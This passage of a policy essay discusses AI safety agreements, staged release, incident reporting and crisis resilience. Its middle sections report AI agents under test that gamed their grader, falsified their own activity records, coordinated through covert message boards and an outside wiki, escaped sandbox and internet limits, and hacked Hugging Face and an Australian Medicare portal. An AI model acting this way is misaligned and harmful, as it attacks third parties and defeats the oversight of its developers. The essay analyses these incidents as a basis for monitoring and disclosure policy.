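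His question also bears on the two-company calculation, in which the leader refuses to sign. Anthropic may think the danger is greater than 15%. It may also expect a slowdown to preserve its lead, because a rival that has to wait just as long can't overtake it. A safety agreement differs from a cartel in its terms, such as whether newcomers can join on equal conditions, whether small developers are exempt, whether the limits cover prices or only dangerous capabilities, and whether somebody outside the industry can change them. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have exempted models below a high capability threshold from licences and audits, which answers part of the objection about newcomers.

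### Those who want a halt and those who reject limits

Some critics think all of these agreements permit too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar argues that people must ban "AI too powerful for humans to control" and that slowing its development isn't enough.

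Unanticipated capabilities give this view some support. Thresholds work only if developers recognize a dangerous step before taking it, and they have often noticed new abilities afterwards. If each increase in scale carries a small chance of an ability nobody can contain, many careful steps still add up to a large risk. At 2% a step, the chance of at least one such outcome in 20 steps is about 33%. Raising the limits whenever developers pass a test slows the increases in scale but does not end them.

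Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it can be made safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes it can be made safe, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. That question distinguishes the objection that China might continue from the objection that the benefits outweigh the risks, which people often confuse. A halt that China joined would resolve only the first.

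A ban also needs a measurable limit. Inspectors can't directly test whether a system is "too powerful to control", so a ban would probably depend on compute, perplexity or test scores and have the same weaknesses as those measures. Supporters of an international treaty against superintelligence concede that it would mean forgoing valuable uses of AI, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and giving up the American lead, but they accept those losses because they consider the race more dangerous. Halting only larger training runs would be easier to check, but models could still improve through reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning.

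Other people reject shared limits altogether. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The Chinese objection has some basis in Amodei's terms. He wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he also wants to keep advanced chips from it and prevent it from catching up during any slowdown. In the two-company example, a follower signs because it gets 45 with the agreement instead of 10 without it. If the agreement required the follower to stay behind and offered nothing in return, the follower would have no reason to sign.

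Trump objects as a leader who expects to win would. On the example's figures, he would be right to refuse a general slowdown unless he put the risk from racing above 29% or the agreement left him a larger share. But both governments publicly opposed Amodei's plan in mid-September, and later that month they agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. Warning the other side about an accident doesn't affect who leads, so a government can agree to it whatever it thinks of its chances of winning.

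## Releasing in stages, watching for surprises and reporting them

A developer that has met its own thresholds, and any it shares with rivals, still won't know everything its model can do. It can limit the damage from a surprise by letting only a few people use the model at first and adding more as evidence comes in. A cautious release might go like this:

| Stage | Who has access | What the company watches | What lets access widen | What reverses the stage |
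|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | A few researchers | Network alerts and the model's written reasoning | Staff have explained every alert | Stop the run and lock away the weights |
| Internal use | Selected staff, on real work | Actions outside the task and attempts to get round restrictions | Several weeks without an unexplained incident | Withdraw the model from staff |
| Trusted outsiders | Outside testers, then a few customers | New uses and successful attacks on the safeguards | The safeguards pass their test | Cancel the accounts |
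| General release | Paying users, then everyone | Rates of misuse and complaints from those affected | The company decides to publish the weights | Switch off a function or go back to the previous model |
| Published weights | Anyone | Whatever outsiders choose to report | | Nothing |

A company can also release individual functions in stages, as OpenAI did when it gave only a small group access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest security tools. If a company pulls back a release, it should test the fix before trying again. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when OpenAI brought back an internal model that had misbehaved, it replayed situations in which the model had gone wrong. OpenAI said its new controls caught far more of the bad actions.

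The more each stage expands a model's use, the more harm it could allow. Suppose a model gets through 10,000 uses at one stage without causing harm. By the rule for test runs without a failure, the true rate of harm could still be about 3 in 10,000, so up to about 30 uses could be harmful if the next stage has 100,000. In general, if a stage passes without harm and the next has k times as many uses, up to about 3k of them could be harmful. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is, since a company might accept 30 rude answers but not 30 attacks on hospitals. These estimates are also optimistic, because new users will do things that earlier ones didn't.

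### The risk before release

A model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. In an August 2026 statement quoted by Constellation Research, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

A company's staff usually run the least restrained version of a model first. Testers run it with safeguards off, tools available and plenty of time, on the company's own network, close to its passwords and the weights of other models. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into systems outside their task. According to OpenAI's technical report, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the software and instructions included in customers' versions.

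Having outsiders test the model doesn't remove this risk. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents in which a badly configured test environment at an outside evaluator let the company's models reach the public internet.

### What developers learn from release, and what they can't

Part of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is Altman's argument that society and technology take time to develop together, so people should get to know each level of AI capability before the next one arrives. Release also gives the developer information it can't get from its own staff. For example, Kojima and colleagues' "step by step" prompt came from outside OpenAI, and so do many of the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. Supporters could add that withholding models makes the eventual jump larger. If a company skips three releases, its customers and their defenders have to cope with four generations of progress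 at once.

Altman traces the strategy to the release of GPT-2. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting this history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argues that the GPT-2 release was already iterative. OpenAI published four versions of increasing size over nine months and shared what it had learned along the way. The dispute matters for later models. OpenAI says it was too cautious and then discovered iterative deployment, while Brundage says the caution was part of iterative deployment from the start.

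The main objection is that people can learn from a surprise only if they survive it and can undo the damage. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That may be too gloomy, but the July agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and OpenAI has since found Astra harder to monitor. A more capable model might do something similar without leaving such a clear record.

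OpenAI accepts part of the objection. Altman says that iterative deployment isn't the company's only safety strategy, and OpenAI expects that some future models may be too dangerous for ordinary release. It might then confine a model to a secure environment or to trusted users, or release only its output. For example, a company could publish a vaccine that its model had designed without releasing the model.

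The argument for release is strongest for abilities whose harm is small, visible and easy to stop, such as writing spam. It also applies to harmless abilities that people need time to get used to. The objection is strongest for making pathogens, for AI systems that copy themselves to outside computers, and for deception good enough to go unnoticed, which nobody can learn from. Hacking falls in between, because a company can repair its servers after an attack but can't retrieve stolen data. In the PHP case, the attacks began within hours.

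A developer doesn't know beforehand which of these an unanticipated capability will be. The developer therefore has good reason to treat the earliest stages as though any mistake would be permanent, and to rely on learning from use only once it has some idea of what the model does.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program using one particular flaw. OpenAI expected the agents to work without internet access, in environments isolated from one another. They could get software only from an internal store they all shared.

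Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, later examined what happened. They published their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

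Many of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them noticed that others were using the same software store, and used a folder name there to ask for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

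The agents also organised themselves. They took names, set up mailboxes, and agreed on signals for telling others to stop or wait. One agent that could run for a long time sent out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercise, because the results would help the others.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answers. Most of their effort after that came from a mistake. They had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the marking program would check how they got each answer and reject any they hadn't earned. OpenAI's marking program didn't check this, so they could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers. Instead, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the marking. They gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data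 and code.

OpenAI was testing for hacking, but it hadn't expected isolated agents to find one another and organise. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained the models to cooperate through an official tool, and that they carried the habit over to situations where they didn't have the tool.

### Two months of warnings

The behaviour had appeared before July. On 12 May an agent in training left a note in the software store asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents began finding such notes. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

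On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store. After finding that agents had taken control of it, investigators rebuilt the store and closed the gap. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet understand why the messages mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

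Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It credited its own AI with helping to detect and investigate the breach, Scientific American reports, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. It shut them out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. While investigating, it found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled passwords on OpenAI's list because its attacker had been using them. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

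OpenAI then shut down the research model and removed the shared store from its test environment. It extended its monitoring of written reasoning to cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that this monitoring requires extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored. A new procedure sets out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop the work.

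OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor after it knew what to look for. The June alert worked, but staff let the test continue. A rule that makes stopping the default, such as OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, addresses that failure more directly than a better monitor would.

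What the monitor counts also matters, because the overall rate of incidents can stay flat while serious ones increase. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious exchanges, in which agents shared data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply.

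The independent investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence of how OpenAI missed the warnings. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the events in May and OpenAI's own response were outside their scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that any important removal is noted in the report. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it.

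In a letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) criticised the restrictions and suggested that the agents had been active more widely than OpenAI had acknowledged. Agents had also been leaving messages on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. According to Fortune (2026), the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, and outside researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out about it. OpenAI discussed the wiki publicly only after Reuters had reported on it (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

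### The Medicare portal and the September pause

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. A website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked its access to some information. The agent got round the restrictions and retrieved files that weren't public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

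Nobody noticed OpenAI's Medicare breach for weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching records of past training and tests for misbehaviour, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the website on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government papers, the agency's staff saw the email a day and a half later, took the website offline on 15 September and informed the prime minister's office on 19 September.

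OpenAI told ITPro that it had used the time between discovery and notification to validate and investigate the facts (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that this had been a mistake and that it's better to warn people based on partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wants to know why the government's own systems missed the breach.

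OpenAI acted much faster in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By the 25th, OpenAI had stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the 11-day pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

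In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert about agents using a message board. In September, the company halted most of its work on its best models after what seems to have been a much smaller breach. The new procedures probably contributed to the change, although OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny by then.

### Comparing the delays

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | September incident |
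|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 July | 19 June | 20 September |
| Detection by OpenAI | Alert on 19 July, connected to the attack on 20 July | By 12 August | By 25 September |
| Notice to the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September | None reported |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September, by the Australian government | By 25 September |
| Correction | Agents shut out on 13 July; OpenAI blocked the tests by 20 July | Website offline on 15 September | Run stopped and wider pause announced by 25 September |
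| From event to detection | 8 days | Up to 54 days | At most 5 days |
| From detection to notice | 1 day | At least 29 days | |
| From event to correction | 2 days at Hugging Face, 9 at OpenAI | 88 days | At most 5 days |

The response times in the Hugging Face case look short partly because they are counted from the attack. OpenAI blocked the tests 69 days after the first note appeared in the software store, and for the 60 days before the attack it didn't recognise the warning.

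A loud attack on a company that is watching its own systems is detected sooner than a quiet one on an old government website. If a stage of a release lasts two weeks and a quiet breach takes 54 days to detect, the company will have widened access long before it learns of the problem. Each stage should therefore last longer than the company usually takes to notice trouble, or the company should learn to detect it faster.

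The number of harmful events before a correction is roughly

uses per day × rate of harm × days until correction

If one use in a million does harm and people use the model ten million times a day, an 88-day delay allows 880 harmful events. Cutting the delay to 9 days reduces the number to 90. With the 88-day delay, limiting access to 1% of those uses reduces it to about 9. Staged access gives a company some protection while its monitoring is still poor, as long as the harm comes from ordinary use and not from the company's own tests.

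### What companies have to report

Three sets of rules on reporting AI incidents are in force or have a starting date:

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary code for meeting a duty in the EU's AI Act that has applied since August 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of weights, or by loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
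| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

The deadlines are short, but they start only when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. They would not have shortened the 54 days in which nobody noticed the Medicare breach. They could have shortened the 29 days that followed, but only if the breach had counted as a reportable incident. It probably wouldn't have, because nobody was hurt and the Australian agency itself rated the impact as low.

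The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, but it is less certain that the Code applies, because most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI never put on the market. OpenAI's public statement came well within the five-day limit. The wiki is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the Code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

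A surprising ability that has harmed nobody generally isn't a reportable incident under any of the three. The one exception is in California, where a developer must report a model that deceives it in order to defeat its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. This applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke such behaviour. Some of the July agents might have met that description, since they falsified parts of their own activity records, but they were trying to fool an automatic marker, and it is debatable whether that counts.

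Two other duties could bring a harmless surprise to a regulator's attention. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Under the EU Code, a company must update the risk report it files with the AI Office if a model's abilities change materially or a near miss undermines the report's earlier conclusions. Both duties depend on the company recognising that the surprise matters, which OpenAI's leaders failed to do in early July.

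OpenAI has said the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears in training or testing. By 18 September it had promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation, according to a news report quoted in the Australian papers. The company still decides when an incident is ready, so the promise might not have shortened the Medicare delay. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

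Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for unintentional violations they report promptly. AI developers could send a similar body a short notice within 72 hours whenever a model gets round a restriction or communicates through a channel nobody gave it, and explain the details later. The rule would need a sensible threshold for reporting, because OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and is searching about 50 petabytes of records for more. But it would have required a report about the message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

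## Building defences that do not depend on predicting the danger

An incident report helps only if whoever receives it can act on it. A government office that heard about the agents' message board in late May could have used the warning only if it already had the legal power to respond and staff who understood the report.

To prepare for emergencies, governments usually rank threats by likelihood and damage, then plan for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official risk register from 2008 to 2020. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) says the resulting plans failed against COVID-19 because they didn't allow for people spreading the disease without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider extremely unlikely. An unanticipated capability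 can't appear in such a ranking because nobody has described it.

Planners can instead look for measures that help against many threats. A hospital that can run for a week without its computer network will cope better with a cyberattack, a faulty software update or a flood in the server room, and its managers don't need to predict which will happen. But a general measure usually works less well against any one threat than a measure designed for that threat, so planners need some way to choose between the two.

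### Choosing without a forecast

Researchers at RAND have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out their method, robust decision-making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It starts with a plan and searches for the futures in which the plan fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

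1. The people making the decision list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. The decision-makers weigh the cost of fixing those weaknesses, change the plan and repeat the process until they are satisfied.

A water agency in Southern California used the method on a 25-year plan that had ignored climate change. In 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than expected. In those futures, rainfall dropped by a tenth or more, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could cut the number of expensive futures from 120 to about 30 just by checking every five years whether supply was keeping up with demand, and correcting the plan if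 it wasn't. It also improved recycling and stored more water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25. Even local people who doubted climate change supported the new plan.

The agency had a good model of how rainfall affects water supply. Nobody has a comparable model of how a new AI ability would affect a country, so planners can't run one thousands of times. They can still make rough estimates and compare regrets. A measure's regret in a particular future is how much worse it does than the best available measure in that future.

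Suppose a government can afford one of three measures. The invented figures below show the damage each would prevent, minus its cost, in billions of pounds. The percentages are the government's guesses at how likely each future is.

| Measure | Known virus spreads (40%) | New pathogen spreads (15%) | Attack on hospital networks (25%) | No disaster (20%) | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine for the known virus | 40 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 37 |
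| Repairs to hospital software | −3 | −3 | 35 | −1 | 43 |
| Emergency staff, respirators and paper backups | 24 | 22 | 20 | −4 | 16 |

A government that prepares for the most likely future buys the vaccine. If hackers then attack the hospitals, it is £37 billion worse off than if it had repaired the software. The emergency package is never the best choice for a disaster that somebody expected, but it leaves the government at most £16 billion worse off than the best choice would have. A government that wants to keep this maximum shortfall as small as possible therefore chooses the package.

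The government can use probabilities without planning only for the likeliest future. If it weights each result by its probability, the emergency package still has the higher average, at 17.1 against 14.8 for the vaccine. The vaccine's average is higher only if the known virus is more than about 48% likely (with the other futures keeping their relative odds). The two methods disagree when somebody is confident in a forecast, and so far there is little basis for confidence in forecasts of AI abilities.

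Choosing by worst regret has a serious flaw: it ignores probability. Suppose someone adds a future with a deadlier form of the known virus, in which the vaccine is worth 100 and the emergency package 60. The package's worst regret rises to 40, so under this rule the government should now buy the vaccine, even if the deadlier virus has a one in a million chance of appearing. Anyone who controls the list of futures can therefore influence the choice. Robust decision-making doesn't require this rule, and planners who use it should at least check whether removing a single far-fetched future changes the answer.

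### Testing a government against many crises

In a summer 2026 study for the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, Mengesha and colleagues apply similar thinking to governments. One of their examples is an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can still ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether anybody has the legal power to make the cloud company switch the machines off.

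They collected scenarios in four areas: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. In each area they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a severe scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the ability to cause it, and whether the AI acts without human approval. They wanted variety because planners who study mostly one kind of threat prepare mostly for that kind. For example, of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for this kind of planning, 12 involved terrorism.

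Next, they listed 65 things that a government might need to be able to do, each consisting of an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. They judged each one against a scenario by asking:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, on a scale of one to three?
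- How much harm would it do, on the same scale?

Each scenario was divided into stages because the ratings depend on timing. Each measure was rated at the earliest stage where a government would know it was needed, agree to use it and be able to make it work.

A government can then use the ratings to choose measures by whatever rule it likes, such as favouring those that help in as many scenarios as possible without doing severe harm, or only those that stop a crisis outright. Under most of the rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried, organising the country's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. But organising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off AI systems in use.

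They concluded that a government would have to prepare nearly all of these abilities in advance. The gap between what was needed and what officials could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do part of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated abilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each of the 12 had an independent 95% chance of working, all 12 would work about 54% of the time.

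Mengesha and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrative. They rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. The full exercise would involve about 1,800 combinations of ability and scenario, with up to five judgements on each. The finding that organising institutions helps almost everywhere may also reflect how broad that category is more than anything about AI.

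The method has limits that more raters wouldn't remove. It counts every scenario equally, so an area with more scenarios gets more weight. The ratings assume a generically competent government, so they can't show whether any actual government has these abilities. They also don't show when to pay for them. All the scenarios come from published work, so the method can't include a kind of crisis that nobody has written about. It is reasonable to hope that a response that works in many very different scenarios has a better chance of working in an unlisted one, but the study doesn't establish this.

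The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and in joint exercises between countries. Some countries may have secret plans that the assessment missed, but such plans are of little use in an emergency if the people who need them don't know they exist.

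### Defences that work against many dangers

In biology, a general defence has to work whatever the pathogen. Most disease surveillance looks for known pathogens, so it could miss one engineered to be unlike them. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes a system that reads all kinds of genetic material in wastewater and nasal swab samples and flags sequences that look engineered. SecureBio, a non-profit, wants to get usable results 3 days after sampling instead of 14, mostly through faster transport and automated laboratory work. If infections were doubling every three days, a warning 11 days earlier would come when there were about a thirteenth as many.

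SecureBio has yet to show that it can work that fast. It plans to check whether the system consistently misses any class of virus, and to pay outsiders to look for ways to evade it. Protecting a whole country would take far more money.

Once an outbreak begins, respirators filter the air regardless of which germ is in it. Far-UVC lamps kill airborne germs with a type of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, and glycol vapours kill them chemically. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, has funded work on all three, including a project to stockpile protective equipment for workers in critical infrastructure. Such stockpiles would help keep power and water running while scientists identified the pathogen. None of these measures would stop a pathogen that spread through food or mosquitoes.

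Vaccines have to match the pathogen, but a country can prepare to make new ones quickly. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the coalition is using GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for the life sciences, in this work. One target is a strain of Ebola that was spreading in central Africa in May 2026 and had no licensed vaccine.

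AI can speed up software repairs, but after finding a flaw, someone also has to write the fix, test it and get millions of people to install it. Suppose finding a flaw and writing a fix takes 30 days, and testing and installing the fix takes another 60. Making the first part ten times faster only reduces the total from 90 days to 63. Automatic updates and faster testing may therefore do more good than a better tool for finding flaws.

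A more general approach is to eliminate a whole class of flaws. Bengio and colleagues describe TRACTOR, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA to translate old programs from the language C into Rust. A mistake in a C program can let an attacker read or change memory that should be off limits, and Rust prevents most mistakes of this kind. Translation therefore protects a program even against many memory flaws that nobody has found. The program would still be open to attacks that used stolen passwords or hardware flaws like the one Altman described.

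When prevention fails, an organisation needs a way to keep going. It can divide its network so that an attacker who gets into one part can't reach the rest, and keep backups offline. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand, which was possible because the manual switches still worked and people remembered how to use them. A company that hands a job over to AI can easily lose both the manual equipment and the skill to use it.

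A fallback may also depend on something else that has failed. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work.

Authority and staff matter in every kind of crisis. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead agency for each type of AI emergency now, and checking which contacts governments already have with AI companies, suppliers and allies. Both steps cost very little. The Australian government took a day and a half to read OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, and a named duty officer reachable by phone would have prevented most of that delay.

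Exercises can show whether these defences work. In 2016 Britain held a three-day exercise on pandemic flu, called Cygnus, which found that the country couldn't cope with a severe pandemic. The government still hadn't fixed several of the problems it exposed when COVID-19 arrived. An exercise for unanticipated capabilities should keep the scenario secret from the participants, since working out what is happening is a large part of responding. The organisers could also take away the participants' AI tools halfway through.

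### Who is paying, and what they have to show for it

Most of the money announced so far comes from AI companies or organisations connected with them.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion over an unstated number of years | AI resilience and curing diseases |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in about a year | The same areas, plus jobs and community programmes |
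| OpenAI | $1 billion | Cybersecurity for essential services, first in the United States |
| British government | £100 million | A laboratory for AI and biosecurity |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million in credits and access to models | The same laboratory |

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has a resilience programme covering biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would give priority to biological defences that work against any pathogen. The Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's detection project. The $130 million is a big increase on the roughly $7.6 million the Foundation paid out in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I.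 Safety and Health* (2026), but it is only about half of one per cent of the Foundation's $25 billion pledge.

*OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's separate commitment offers AI tools, training and technical help. The British laboratory is part of a £165 million programme, according to *Silicon meets DNA* (Hindustan Times). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies are contributing credits and access to their models, not cash. Credits are worth less to the laboratory than the same amount in pounds because it can't use them to pay biologists or buy freezers.

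Many resilience measures have been announced, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against dangers from AI. In one reported success, Google's AI agent Big Sleep helped stop attackers from exploiting a software flaw in 2025. Evidence is scarce partly because many of the measures are new, and partly because a defence against a rare disaster may go years without a real test. Funders could learn more by paying for trials with a measurable result, as the Foundation has done with SecureBio's three-day target.

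The source of the money also creates a conflict of interest. SecureBio assesses OpenAI's models for biological risks while its detection team takes money from OpenAI's parent foundation. SecureBio says that its assessment and detection teams have separate leaders and budgets, and that the grant does not limit what it can publish. These safeguards are sensible, but public money would avoid the conflict. It would also be steadier, since the Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI shares and would shrink if the company did badly.

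### The window before everyone has the capability

A new ability usually appears first in a model that one company controls. Later, other developers publish the weights of models that can do the same thing, and then nobody can restrict who uses it. Defenders can prepare in the time between. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by about 4 months, and AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months for computer security tasks.

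Suppose a defence, such as a major software update, takes 6 months to reach 80% of users, and defenders start on the day the ability first appears. If open models catch up after 4 months, anyone can attack for 2 months before the defence reaches 80% of users. If open models take 7 months, the defence reaches that level a month before they catch up.

How many people are still exposed depends on how fast the update spreads. Assume that the same proportion of the remaining users install it each month:

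| When defenders start | Users unprotected if open models take 4 months | Users unprotected if open models take 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before the ability appears in a released model | 15% | 7% |
| On the day of release | 34% | 15% |
| 2 months after release | 58% | 26% |

A company can let defenders start early by giving them access to a model before its release, as OpenAI does with its strongest security tools. Starting three months early helps as much as if open models took three months longer to catch up. But defenders can start working on an unanticipated capability only after somebody notices it. If that happens three months after the capability appears, and open models catch up after four, the defenders have one month left.

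The published lags are also averages over tests that already exist. An open model could match a closed one on those tests and still lack an ability that nobody has measured, or the reverse. The window closes early if someone steals the weights or tricks the closed model into helping. It can be much shorter for a particular flaw than for the general ability to find flaws, because publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. In the PHP case, attacks began within hours.

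### Resilience or restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, such as better defences for hospitals, which help no matter who has a powerful model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They oppose limits on who can build powerful models because such limits get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, leave AI in the hands of a few companies, and can fail if a single model leaks.

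This argument is strong in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same AI as attackers and repair their systems first. It is weaker in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Restriction can also give resilience measures time to work. In the example above, delaying open models from 4 months to 6 would cut the share of unprotected users from 34% to 20%, provided that users install the update during the delay.

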